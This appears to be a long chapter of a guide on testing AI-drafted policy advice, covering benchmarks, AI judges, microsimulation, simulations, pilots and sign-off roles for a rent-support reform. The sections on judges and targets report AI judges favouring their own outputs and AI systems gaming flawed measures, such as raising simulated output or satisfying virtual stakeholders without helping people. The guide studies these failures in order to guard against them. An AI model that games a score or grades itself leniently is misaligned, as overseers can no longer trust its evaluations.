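*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PolicyBench, a set of about 21,000 questions on Chinese and US policy, mostly multiple choice or true-or-false. The best of 11 models, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 66%. Models did worst at recalling details such as dates and provisions, and best at applying a policy to a given situation. This is a reason to give a model the text of a policy instead of relying on its memory.

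*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) asks models to find and interpret clauses, propose solutions and judge compliance, in Chinese and English. An AI judge marks the answers against a reference. DeepSeek-R1 again scored highest, at 77%, and compliance was the hardest task on average. The smallest Llama model's answers most resembled the reference texts (similarity 0.71), but only 40% of them were correct. Yang and colleagues attribute such results to models repeating the policy's clauses without answering the question.

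They also trained a small model on part of the benchmark, which raised its accuracy on the rest from about 53% to 96%. Much of that gain may not carry over to new policies. They split the questions randomly between training and testing, and several questions can come from one policy, so the model had probably trained on many of the policies in the test. Bao and colleagues avoided this problem by putting all questions about a policy in the same set.

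*Sci2Pol* is closer to real drafting. It compares models' briefs with 85 briefs that scientists wrote about their own papers. Grok 3 came first among 13 models, averaging 77 out of 100 across tasks that ranged from ordering sentences to writing the whole brief. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the written tasks, so those scores depend on how well it judges. All three benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier.

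None of this shows whether an AI system suits a ministry's own work. Rystrøm and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. They found no benchmark that used realistic, connected tasks from the public sector and also reported cost and fairness. About 21% of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both.

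A language model did most of the labelling for this survey. It labelled tasks as realistic and connected more readily than the researchers did, which strengthens the finding that no benchmark qualifies. But it applied a stricter standard for public-sector work, so it may have missed a few relevant papers. The survey also recorded only whether a benchmark measured fairness, not how well. A ministry that cares about rural tenants would have to build its own test, with cases from its own scheme and separate scores for rural and urban households.

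### How accurate AI judges are

Expert raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI judges. A judge can pick the better of two texts, give one text a score, or decide whether a text meets a single criterion. The last method suits a rubric best, because a person can check each verdict against the passage it concerns.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest recent test. It collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models, released up to April 2026, on which of two answers was better. Accuracy depended heavily on the material. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each chose it 96% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B chose it 66% of the time. On MT-Bench, where the right answer is the one human experts preferred, all three agreed with the experts about 85% of the time. A department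 that tested judges only on preferences would have seen no difference between the three models.

Norman and colleagues argue that 85% agreement with experts on MT-Bench overstates the AI judges' ability, because kappa is only about 0.5. Chance agreement, which they blame for the gap, explains only part of it. If judges and experts would agree a third of the time by chance, as the paper assumes, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78. The percentage also excludes cases that the experts called a tie, while the kappa figures apparently include them. The judges therefore seem to have particular trouble recognising when two answers are equally good. In a ministry, such a judge might pick a winner between two equally good plans.

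None of these tests involved policy, and Norman and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so a ministry should expect different figures for its own rubric. It should test the judge on plans that experts have already scored, and also test for errors the judge makes consistently, since those will not show up as disagreement between runs.

One such error is position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the order. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated a comparison, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1. But it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would have split evenly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as consistent and chose the answer in one position about 62% of the time. The ministry should run each comparison in both orders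 to catch this bias, and record a tie if the winner changes. Scoring each plan on its own avoids the problem.

Older AI judges tended to prefer longer answers, but this bias also seems to have faded. In this test, length had almost no relationship with the verdict for any of the 21 models. The result comes from one set of instructions, so a ministry that uses a different rubric should still check whether long plans score better.

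### Judges that favour their own work

An AI judge may also score its own text too leniently. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a computer can verify, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a test. For outputs that failed a criterion, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

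Some AI judges were over 50% more likely to pass their own failed outputs than those of other models. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to do so, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. It very rarely passed other models' faulty code, so a modest number of mistakes about its own was enough to produce this large ratio. On simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, most judges also favored their own outputs, but for many of them the difference could have been due to chance.

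AI judges' bias toward their own output persisted with objective criteria and was stronger with subjective ones. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, it shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable to the bias than criteria about accuracy. HealthBench had no independent answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five AI judges as the standard. Some models were harsher on themselves than on others.

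PubRec-Bench is weaker evidence of the same bias. Edwards and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Command R+ gave higher scores to their own recommendations. When the models wrote without a worked example, their average scores for their own recommendations across the three sets of reports were 2.35 for GPT-4o and 2.32 for Command R+. With an example, the averages were 2.14 and 2.34. Command R+ favoured its own recommendations only when the models had an example. Such small and inconsistent differences could easily reflect the quality of the texts.

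A ministry can reduce self-preference by choosing a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the plan. It can also take the majority verdict of a panel of judges. In Pombal and colleagues' test, a panel of five models from different families was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, though some bias remained. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental coach, cites evidence that a mixed panel of small judges can track human ratings more closely than one large judge. The ministry still needs to test the panel against human scores, because its members can make the same mistakes.

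### Sensitivity to wording

The wording of a criterion can change the verdict. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on negative criteria, which count against a text that meets them, than on positive ones. "Names the body responsible" is therefore a safer criterion than "Fails to name the body responsible", and people also find it easier to mark.

Rystrøm and colleagues first gave their language model the same instructions as the human labellers, then revised the definitions over three rounds. The final model agreed well with the researchers on fairness (alpha of 0.79) but poorly on whether tasks were connected (0.29). It found connected tasks in 27% of the papers, while the researchers found them in 9%. On fairness, the researchers had reached only 0.48 with each other, but they tested the model only against labels on which they both agreed. This probably removed the hardest cases,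 so the model's higher score does not show that it judges fairness better than they do.

Norman and colleagues used a single template for every judge, so their results cannot show how much a rewording would matter. A ministry can test this by writing each criterion in three ways that its experts accept as equivalent and having the judge apply all three to the same 100 plans. If the verdict on a plan changes with the wording, the result for that plan is "cannot tell", and a person should read it. If a criterion often produces this result, it is probably too vague.

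The consistency of an AI judge's verdicts also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at 1. The log should therefore record the temperature and the model's version as well as the prompt.

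### From flags to a failure rate

Suppose the ministry's AI judge makes 1,000 checks, each of one plan against one criterion, and the plan fails the criterion in 100 of them. The judge catches 80% of these failures but also flags 10% of the 900 checks in which the plan meets the criterion.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No failure | 90 | 810 | 900 |
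| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The 830 passes contain 20 failures, or 2.4%. Before the check, 10% of the cases were failures, so the judge removed most of the failures. But small error rates add up across criteria, as they do across factual claims. If the errors are independent, about 38% of the plans that pass 20 criteria will still contain at least one failure (1 − 0.976²⁰).

More than half of the flagged plans are good, so rejecting them all would discard more good plans than bad ones. The judge's overall accuracy is also misleading. It is right in 890 cases out of 1,000, but a judge that passed every plan would be right in 900 and catch no failures. A ministry should ask what share of failures the judge catches and what share of good plans it wrongly flags, not just how accurate it is overall.

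In practice, nobody knows that there are 100 failures. The ministry sees only that the judge flagged 17% of the checks, which is not the failure rate. To estimate the real rate, experts can check random samples of the flagged and passed cases separately, without knowing which are which. Suppose they check 100 of the 170 flagged cases and find 47 real failures, then check 200 of the 830 passed cases and find 5. The estimate is

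0.17 × 47% + 0.83 × 2.5% ≈ 10%

The 95% margin of error is about two percentage points. Checking only the flagged cases would be a mistake, because it would reveal the judge's false alarms but none of the failures it missed.

The same samples show how good the judge is. Flagged failures make up about 8% of all the checks and missed failures about 2%, so the judge catches roughly 80% of failures. It wrongly flags about 10% of the rest. With these figures, the ministry can estimate the failure rate in a later batch from the flags alone:

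failure rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

This gives (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%, for the first batch, as it should. If the judge flags 24% of the next batch, the estimated failure rate is 20%. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same two kinds of error.

The estimate is sensitive to small mistakes in measuring the judge's error rates. If the judge really flags 12% of good plans, the first batch had a failure rate of 7.4%, not 10%. The formula also assumes that the judge performs as well on the new batch as on the old one. A new model may make subtler errors that the judge catches less often, which would lower the flag rate and make the plans appear to have improved. The experts should therefore label a fresh sample whenever the ministry changes the judge,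 the rubric or the model that writes the plans.

### Repeated runs

The ministry should repeat both the judging and the writing of recommendations. Norman and colleagues recommend running a judge at least three times on the same material. The reuse of stored answers has to be switched off, or the software may return its first verdict again. Repeated runs can reveal unstable verdicts, but consistent verdicts may still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small judge models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters.

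The team can give the AI system the same prompt and documents 20 times and sort the resulting plans by their main proposal. Suppose 12 plans raise the starting award, 5 send advisers to villages, and 3 introduce an online form. The system can then recommend at least three different options, and the minister should see all of them. Even if all 20 plans made the same proposal, the system might still propose something else up to 14% of the time. At that rate, 20 matching runs would occur by chance about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

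The team should decide on the number of runs beforehand and keep every result.

### Paired prompts

To check whether the advice depends on a detail that should not matter, the team writes two prompts that differ only in that detail, since repeating one prompt cannot show this. To test political framing, one version might describe the rent reform as help for struggling families and the other as a way to reduce dependence on benefits, with the same figures and question in both. To test whether the beneficiary matters, the team can describe two districts with the same incomes, rents and distances, and swap only their names.

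The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, from the US think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, applies this method to diplomacy. It has 400 multiple-choice scenarios about matters such as whether to escalate a dispute. The researchers wrote the scenarios about "Actor A" and "Actor B", then filled in different countries, which produced 66,473 answers. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), the paper on the results, reports that models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and the UK. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these biases may have changed.

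A difference between countries is not always a bias. A model may be drawing on the fact that one of them has nuclear weapons or a treaty with the other side, which an adviser would also take into account. The same applies to rural and urban tenants, who face different obstacles. Before the test, the team should write down which differences would be justified and include enough detail in the prompt that the name adds no relevant information.

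One pair of answers proves little, because the advice might have changed even if the framing had stayed the same. Suppose the team runs 50 pairs and checks whether each answer recommends cutting the scheme. In 35 pairs the two answers match. In 12, the system recommends a cut only under the "dependence" framing, and in 3 only under the "struggling families" framing. If framing made no difference, the 15 mismatches should split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 3 would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time. The team has good reason to think the framing affects the advice, and should rewrite the prompt in neutral terms.

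Framing could also change the quality of the work without changing the conclusion, so blind raters should score both versions with the rubric.

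## Testing the likely effects

Experts can judge whether a rent-support plan looks workable, but its cost and its benefit to tenants depend on how tens of thousands of households respond to the new rules. Analysts have four main ways to estimate these effects. Tax-and-benefit microsimulation applies the old and new rules to a representative sample of households. An agent-based model simulates people who respond to the rules and to one another. Back-testing checks how well a forecasting method predicts the effects of past reforms. A pilot applies the proposed reform to a limited number of people.

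| Method | Inputs | Outputs | Main assumptions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsimulation | Household survey or payment records; old and new rules | Cost; gains and losses by type of household | The sample resembles the population; people behave as before | Wrong number of claimants |
| Agent-based model | Simulated people and rules for how they act | Patterns over time, such as take-up spreading through a village | The rules resemble how real people decide | A believable result from wrong rules |
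| Back-test | Past reforms and the data available before them | Size of the forecasting errors | The next reform resembles past ones | The forecaster already knew the results |
| Pilot | Two similar groups, only one of which gets the reform | Difference between the groups | Without the reform, both would have changed alike | An effect that shrinks elsewhere |

### Applying the rules to a sample of households

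UKMOD, a microsimulation model maintained by the University of Essex, uses data from the government's Family Resources Survey, which covered 16,754 households in 2023–24. It calculates each household's taxes and benefits under the current rules and under the reform. It then multiplies each result by a weight, the number of households in the population that the surveyed one represents. Adding up the weighted results gives the national cost and the number of households that gain or lose.

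Each surveyed household represents about 1,700 real ones on average, so the survey would include about 23 of the 40,000 households eligible for rent support and about five of the 8,000 rural ones. These are far too few to estimate the effects reliably, so the ministry should run the calculation on its own payment records and use a separate survey for eligible households that don't claim.

Predicting who will claim is difficult. UKMOD assumes that 57% of eligible working-age people with jobs claim Housing Benefit, and 96% of those without. Van de Ven and Popova (2026) warn in *UKMOD Country Report 2023-2030* that these rates are an increasingly weak basis for forecasts, because the official statistics behind them have not been updated for people below pension age since 2021. The government's current estimates cover only pensioners, according to *Background information and methodology for financial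 year ending 2024* (2025). UKMOD also generally assumes that a larger award does not make people more likely to claim, which is doubtful for a reform that raises the starting award.

Take-up can also change for reasons that a fixed rate misses. *Unclaimed support* (Popova, Vella and colleagues, 2026) found that take-up of working-age benefits gradually declined as Universal Credit replaced older benefits, apart from a temporary rise during the pandemic. It also found that eligible households with higher incomes were less likely to claim. If the same is true of rent support, new claimants would tend to receive smaller awards than current ones.

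UKMOD's largest known error in this area is its estimate of Housing Benefit spending in 2023, which is £5.8 billion, or more than a third, below the official figure. The benefit rules are not the source of the error, because the survey's own total is almost identical to UKMOD's. Van de Ven and Popova suspect that respondents misreport the benefit or that the sample under-represents recipients. The ministry should therefore compare total spending too when it tests its own program against past awards.

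### Whether the reform stays within budget

The repaired reform passes R2.1 but must also meet R1, which requires a 95% probability that the yearly cost is at most £50 million. Suppose the microsimulation estimates this cost at £46 million, with a standard error of £4 million. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the ministry drew a different sample of households.

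An official who looked only at the central estimate would pass the reform. But the limit is just one standard error above it:

(50 − 46) ÷ 4 = 1

If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the cost has a 16% chance of exceeding £50 million, and R1 allows only 5%. The 95th percentile, the cost that the reform has a 95% chance of staying below, is

46 + 1.645 × 4 = £52.6 million

R1 therefore fails. To pass with the same standard error, the central estimate would have to be at most £43.4 million (50 − 1.645 × 4).

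The ministry could try to make up the missing £2.6 million by withdrawing support faster from households above £1,400 a month, whom R2 does not protect. It could also reduce the standard error with a larger sample. Passing with a central estimate of £46 million would require reducing the standard error to about £2.4 million, which takes roughly 2.7 times as many households.

The standard error does not include errors in the model, and a larger sample would not correct them. Tripling the number of respondents would not fix a survey in which people misreport their benefits. If the higher starting award attracted 9% more claimants, each receiving the average award, the cost would exceed £50 million even with a perfect sample.

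*Uncertainty assessment of spatial dynamic microsimulations* (2025) notes that analysts have no agreed standard for reporting these uncertainties. One practical method is to change one assumption at a time and rerun the model. *The Longitudinal Health, Income, and Employment Model (LHIEM)* (2025) reports results for seven main variants of a health-policy model and more than 20 others. One of the most revealing variants changed how the model matched people's health to real data, a step that the headline result doesn't show.

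The ministry can also use its past costings to estimate the error that comes from sources other than sampling. Suppose this error has typically been £3 million. If the two kinds of error are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(4² + 3²), or £5 million. The chance of overspending rises to 21%, and the central estimate would have to be £41.8 million or less. The ministry should do this calculation whether or not an official body later certifies the costing.

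### Simulating people who respond

Microsimulation usually holds behaviour fixed, but landlords may raise rents when support rises, and a tenant who gets help may tell the neighbours. An agent-based model can include such reactions. It gives each simulated person, or agent, circumstances and rules for acting. At each step, the agents' actions change the situation that others face at the next step.

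Programmers traditionally had to write every rule in a simulation by hand. A language model can instead play each tenant from a short description of age, income and family. But *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) points out that researchers have not calibrated most of these simulations against data on what people actually did. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers relied mainly on "believability", or whether people or language models found the behaviour convincing. A simulated tenant's natural-sounding account of why she didn't apply does not make the forecast for 8,000 rural households more accurate.

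A simulation can produce a realistic overall pattern without showing what caused it, as *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) argues. Take-up might rise in a simulation because neighbours talk, or because the language model tends to accept any offer of help. The ministry can test the first explanation by stopping the agents from talking and checking whether the rise disappears. It should repeat the test with other models and wordings, since both can change the result. A stronger check is whether the simulation reproduces an effect that researchers have measured in real people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses a field experiment for this comparison.

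Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) are more sceptical in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*. They argue that the usual tests of predictive accuracy don't work for policy simulations, because nobody can observe what would have happened under policies the government did not choose. They want the people affected to help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions before anyone builds the model. For rent support, a tenant might point out that the simulation assumes every household has internet access. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) notes that social scientists have long used agent-based models to explore possible mechanisms rather than to predict. Exploring mechanisms is also the safer use here. A simulation might suggest that landlords' reactions matter, and the ministry could then look for evidence about rents.

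### Homelessness policies in a simulated Barcelona

*What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI policy advice against experts and an agent-based model. The study used 40 scenarios for each of four places (Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau) and ten that were not tied to any city. Each scenario described a choice facing a homelessness charity and offered four policies. Six language models chose a policy and ranked all four.

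One expert in each of Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend ranked the policies in ten local scenarios and the ten general ones. Macau had no expert. The table gives the main published comparisons, which involve GPT-4.1. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means they are in reverse order.

| Comparison | Same first choice | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert, local scenarios | 50% | 0.20 |
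| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert, local scenarios | 60% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert, general scenarios | 20% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert, general scenarios | 60% | 0.33 |
| The two experts, general scenarios | 40% | 0.07 |

Choosing at random would match an expert 25% of the time. Le Coz and colleagues find it notable that GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert more than the two experts agreed with each other. But each row covers only ten scenarios, so the difference between 60% and 40% is two scenarios. GPT-4.1 also wrote the scenarios, based on one that the researchers drafted by hand.

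The disagreements are more informative than the percentages. GPT-4.1 tended to choose policies that protect life and health, while the experts more often chose training, participation and community ties. There were exceptions, such as the case of an open-air drug scene in Johannesburg, where the expert wanted more policing. GPT-4.1 ranked that option last and preferred a supervised site for drug use on the grounds that it would save the most lives, so the two choices rest partly on different values.

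The researchers then took three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert had chosen different policies. The model of Barcelona contained 80 agents with 14 needs, such as food, shelter and friendship. Each hour, an agent chose among 11 actions using a table of how well each action met each need. DeepSeek-R1 read the policy and changed a few numbers in that table. The researchers simulated two months, ten times with the policy and ten times without it.

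The next table gives the change in how well homeless agents' needs were met, on a scale from 0 to 1. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Scenario and policy | Physical needs | Safety | Belonging | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | +0.019 | +0.032 | +0.021 | +0.037 |
| 1, expert | −0.004* | +0.026 | −0.036 | +0.027 |
| 3, language model | +0.012* | +0.031 | +0.012* | +0.036 |
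| 3, expert | +0.011 | +0.030 | +0.009* | +0.035 |
| 5, language model | +0.014* | +0.031 | +0.014* | +0.038 |
| 5, expert | +0.002* | +0.029 | −0.016 | +0.033 |

Le Coz and colleagues conclude that the language model's policies might meet homeless people's needs better overall. They scored higher than the expert's on every measure, although the gap was never more than 0.003 in the third scenario. In the other two scenarios, belonging decreased with the expert's policy.

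These results provide little evidence about Barcelona. The researchers prompted DeepSeek-R1 to identify the needs that the policy would improve most and to make at least two to four changes, typically of 0.01 to 0.03. The small positive effects largely reflect these instructions, not data on past policies. The significance tests measure only how much the simulation varies from run to run, so they cannot show whether DeepSeek-R1 changed the right numbers.

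The first scenario shows how much the simulation left out. The charity had to recommend a use for €24 million: container homes, permanent flats, rent vouchers with job support, or a community land trust. But the agents could not rent or move into a home. Of their 11 possible actions, only going to a reception centre met their need for shelter. The container homes would also have taken up to 18 months to build, and the simulation ended after two months.

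The simulation can still show how one set of written assumptions leads to a result, and anyone who disagrees with them can change them and run it again. For instance, a caseworker could object to the missing homes because Le Coz and colleagues published the full table of actions. Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025), in *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, propose a richer model that could draw on questionnaires with homeless people about their priorities. Curto also worked on the Le Coz study.

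### Testing forecasts on past reforms

A back-test gives the forecaster only the information available before a past reform, then compares the forecast with what happened. This is simple with a microsimulation, because the analyst can load the survey data and policy rules from before the reform. However, a language model's training text may include the results, in which case a correct answer would not show that the model can forecast.

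Models can also get a policy's effects wrong when the findings are well known. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 well-known policy findings. One came from daycare centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Lateness increased, apparently because parents came to see the fine as a price. The models got this right only 39% of the time. The choice of model mattered a great deal, since GPT-5.2 answered 96% of all questions correctly and GPT-4.1 only 68%.

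Taking the majority answer from ten runs raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Adding a fictitious consensus among analysts that the policy had made no difference lowered accuracy to 57%, from 81% with a plain question. If an official mentions the department's own view in a prompt, the model may repeat that view.

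*GPS-Bench* (2026) describes 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025 in neutral terms to make it harder for models to recall what happened. In 77% of cases, its simulated stakeholders correctly predicted whether the proposal became law. This does not show that they can predict a policy's effects, because lawmakers can pass harmful policies and reject useful ones.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides a much better test. Researchers often register a trial's plan before running it. Vivalt gave these plans to language models and asked them to forecast the size of each effect, using only trials whose results first appeared after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that predicted the average effect in the other papers.

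The models estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. They gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Vivalt suggests using such forecasts when a decision-maker has no trial to rely on.

For R5, though, even a small error matters. When take-up is 70%, a standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 46 percentage points, so an error of 0.053 standard deviations is 2.4 points. The ministry needs rural take-up to rise by three points, so a forecast of exactly three would leave considerable doubt about whether the reform would reach the target. Vivalt's sample also consists mostly of randomised trials with detailed plans, and a new recommendation drafted by an AI system may give the forecaster much less detail.

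The number of separate reforms in a back-test matters more than the number of questions. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) asks language models and 12 people to forecast the effects of changes to fact-checking on the Chinese platform Weibo. Its 40 questions cover only five policies, so misunderstanding one policy could make eight answers wrong. Vivalt addresses this problem by giving each paper equal weight.

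### Pilots with a comparison group

A pilot avoids the problem of recall because nobody knows the result yet. Random selection is the most reliable way to form the two groups because it leaves only chance differences between them. Randomised trials are possible in housing policy. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues ran one in Seattle with families who held housing vouchers.

Suppose the ministry introduces the rent reform in some rural districts with 2,000 eligible households. The number receiving support rises from 1,400 to 1,500, so take-up appears to increase by five points. In comparison districts of the same size, without the reform, it rises from 1,400 to 1,460. The estimated effect is

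(1,500 − 1,400) − (1,460 − 1,400) = 40 households

That is two points, one short of the three R5 needs. The estimate assumes the pilot districts would also have gained 60 households without the reform. If the ministry had chosen them for their energetic managers, that assumption would probably be false.

The scheme may be too small for a conclusive pilot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 73%, the ministry would need about 3,500 eligible households in each group, or 7,000 of the 8,000 in rural areas. It would need more if it assigned whole districts, because households in one district tend to resemble each other. A phased start is more practical. Half the districts would begin a year early, and the rest would serve as the comparison group until they join.

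When analysts can't control who takes part in a programme, they can compare participants with similar people in administrative records. Social Finance, a nonprofit, describes a method for evaluating job training that links participants to anonymised US census and tax data and finds comparable people who did not train. Social Finance considers the estimates as reliable as those from randomised trials, and researchers have checked the method against such trials. The method may not work as well for benefits, where claimants and non-claimants can differ in ways that no record captures.

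The results of a sound pilot may also not hold in other places. Vivalt used earlier data on 20 kinds of development programme to predict each study's result from other studies of the same kind. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations, which would be about four percentage points of take-up. A ministry applying a result from one set of districts to others therefore needs a wider margin of error than the result's standard error suggests, particularly if the pilot had extra staff.

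### Meeting the target and defeating its purpose

In the early 2000s, hospitals in England had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006 how some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. The recorded waits met the target but left out the time patients spent outside, and the waiting ambulances could not answer other calls.

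An AI system can exploit a flawed measure without intending to cheat, because it searches for whatever raises the score. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model used a simulated economy to choose pension policies that would raise national output. It chose later retirement and, from 2017, generally lower contributions than a model working without the simulation. People worked more hours but could consume only modestly more. The policy raised output, but citizens might not consider it an improvement.

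Searching through many plans also favours those that the test happens to make look better than they are. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 reforms, each with a true cost of £50 million, and the ministry estimates each cost with an independent standard error of £4 million. On average, the lowest of the 100 estimates would be about £40 million. That reform would comfortably pass R1, although it has no real advantage over the other 99. The ministry should therefore set aside part of its household data and use it only to re-estimate the cost of the chosen plan.

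The same danger exists when simulated people provide the score. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a language model that repeatedly revised a crime-reduction strategy to satisfy virtual stakeholders. The result was more detailed and better supported than a strategy from a single request, but RAND considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion. After many rounds of revision, a plan may satisfy the virtual stakeholders without helping residents.

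Held-out indicators, which measure the policy's purpose but are never shown to the AI system, are a useful defence. Examples include rent arrears, evictions and travel time to an office. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions publishes another that a take-up target would miss. Its *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* estimates that existing claimants could have received another £3.7 billion in 2025–26 if the department had had accurate information about their circumstances. Once officials put a held-out indicator into the prompt, they need a new one.

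A distributional table helps too, because it shows who pays for an average gain. For the repaired rent reform, it would include these rows:

| Monthly income | Present award | Repaired award | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £400 | £432 | +£32 |
| £1,400 | £320 | £320 | £0 |
| £2,000 | £200 | £152 | −£48 |
| £2,500 | £100 | £12 | −£88 |
| £2,800 | £40 | £0 | −£40 |

The reform passes R2.1 because it protects the poorest fifth, but every household above £1,400 that now gets an award would lose money. Those between about £2,543 and £3,000 would get nothing. R5 measures take-up among households eligible under the present rules, so take-up would also fall as current recipients in this range lost their awards. Withdrawing support even faster to meet R1 would make both problems worse. The minister may accept these losses, but should see them before deciding.

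The third remedy is adversarial review, in which someone tries to show how the plan could meet every requirement and still leave tenants worse off. A reviewer might ask whether offices could raise take-up by approving tiny awards, or whether landlords would capture the increase through higher rents. A second language model can generate more possibilities, and people who run the scheme can say which are realistic. The reviewer should not report to the team that wrote the plan.

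### Monitoring after adoption

Once the reform starts, the ministry can compare the forecasts with real payments. Before the first payment goes out, it should decide what to monitor and what results would make it change course. Otherwise officials can explain away each disappointing figure and ask for another year.

| Measure | Frequency | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award of each household in the poorest fifth, compared with the old formula | Monthly | Any shortfall | Pay the difference and correct the rule |
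| Total spending | Quarterly | Above £12.5 million for two quarters running | Minister reviews the taper |
| Rural and urban take-up | Yearly survey | Gap clearly above five points after two years | Minister changes the reform or ends it |

The ministry can monitor R2 without any sampling by keeping the old formula running alongside the new one. Spending and caseloads come from routine records. DWP, for example, compiles regular tables of both, and its *Guidance and methodology* lists estimating the cost of reforms among their uses. Payment errors take longer to find. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* relies on a specialist team to check a sample of claims, and its 2025–26 estimates use claims sampled from September 2024 to October 2025. A new fault could go undetected for a year or more, so the ministry should check its own sample of awards in the first weeks.

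A condition for reversing the reform should depend only on changes the reform caused. If a factory closes, more tenants will qualify and spending will rise under any formula. The ministry can rerun the microsimulation with the actual rents and incomes to estimate how much of the overspend comes from the reform. If districts are joining the reform in phases, the ministry can also compare those that have joined with those still waiting.

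Reversing the reform can also cause harm, because going back to the old formula would cut the award of a household on £1,000 a month by £32. This would break R2 when measured against the support that households receive by then. The minister should decide in advance how to handle the cut, for example by letting existing claimants keep the higher award for a fixed period, and should confirm that the law allows it. A clause that ends the reform after three years unless the minister renews it would also force a decision on whether to keep it. In either case, the ministry should keep the original forecasts beside the actual results, because the differences provide the error margin for its next costing.

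## Review and sign-off inside government

Before the rent reform can start, an official has to approve the analysis behind it. The ministry has a solver's proof, a list of checked claims, expert scores and a costing, produced by different people and programs at different times. Someone has to confirm that all these checks were sound and covered the same version of the plan, and answer for that judgement if it is wrong.

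### Four roles

The Government Analysis Function divides the work among a commissioner, an analyst, an assurer and an approver. A team can fill any of these roles, but one person is accountable for each. The housing ministry might fill them like this:

| Role | Person | Work | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Head of housing support policy | Gets the requirements agreed, accepts the result, keeps to its limits | Specification and design, before the AI system runs; acceptance at the end |
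| Analyst | Official who runs the AI system | Writes the prompt, chooses the documents, runs the first checks, corrects errors | Validation record |
| Assurer | Economist from another team | Reviews those checks, adds more, reports errors | Assurance statement |
| Approver | The ministry's chief analyst | Questions the other two and decides whether the checking was adequate | Sign-off |

The assurer should see the design before the AI system runs, because some problems are hard to fix later. For example, the economist might ask that the system give a page number for every figure it takes from a source. The economist then reports any errors in the draft to the analyst, and checks the draft again after the analyst has corrected them. The chief analyst reads the evidence and challenges it, without repeating the checks.

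Approving an analysis is different from approving the policy it assesses. The repaired rent reform still fails the budget limit (R1), but the chief analyst can sign off the analysis as sound if it reports this correctly. The minister cannot treat that signature as support for the reform.

On a small job, one person can hold several roles, but should never be both analyst and assurer. An analyst who misunderstood R2 while writing the prompt will probably misunderstand it again while checking the answer. Suppose a draft contains 30 errors, and the analyst and the assurer would each find 70% of them. The analyst misses nine. If the assurer's misses are independent of the analyst's, about three errors remain, but if both tend to miss the same ones, all nine could. The assurer should therefore work from the specification and the sources first, and hear the analyst's explanation afterwards.

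### Who the analyst is when a model did the analysis

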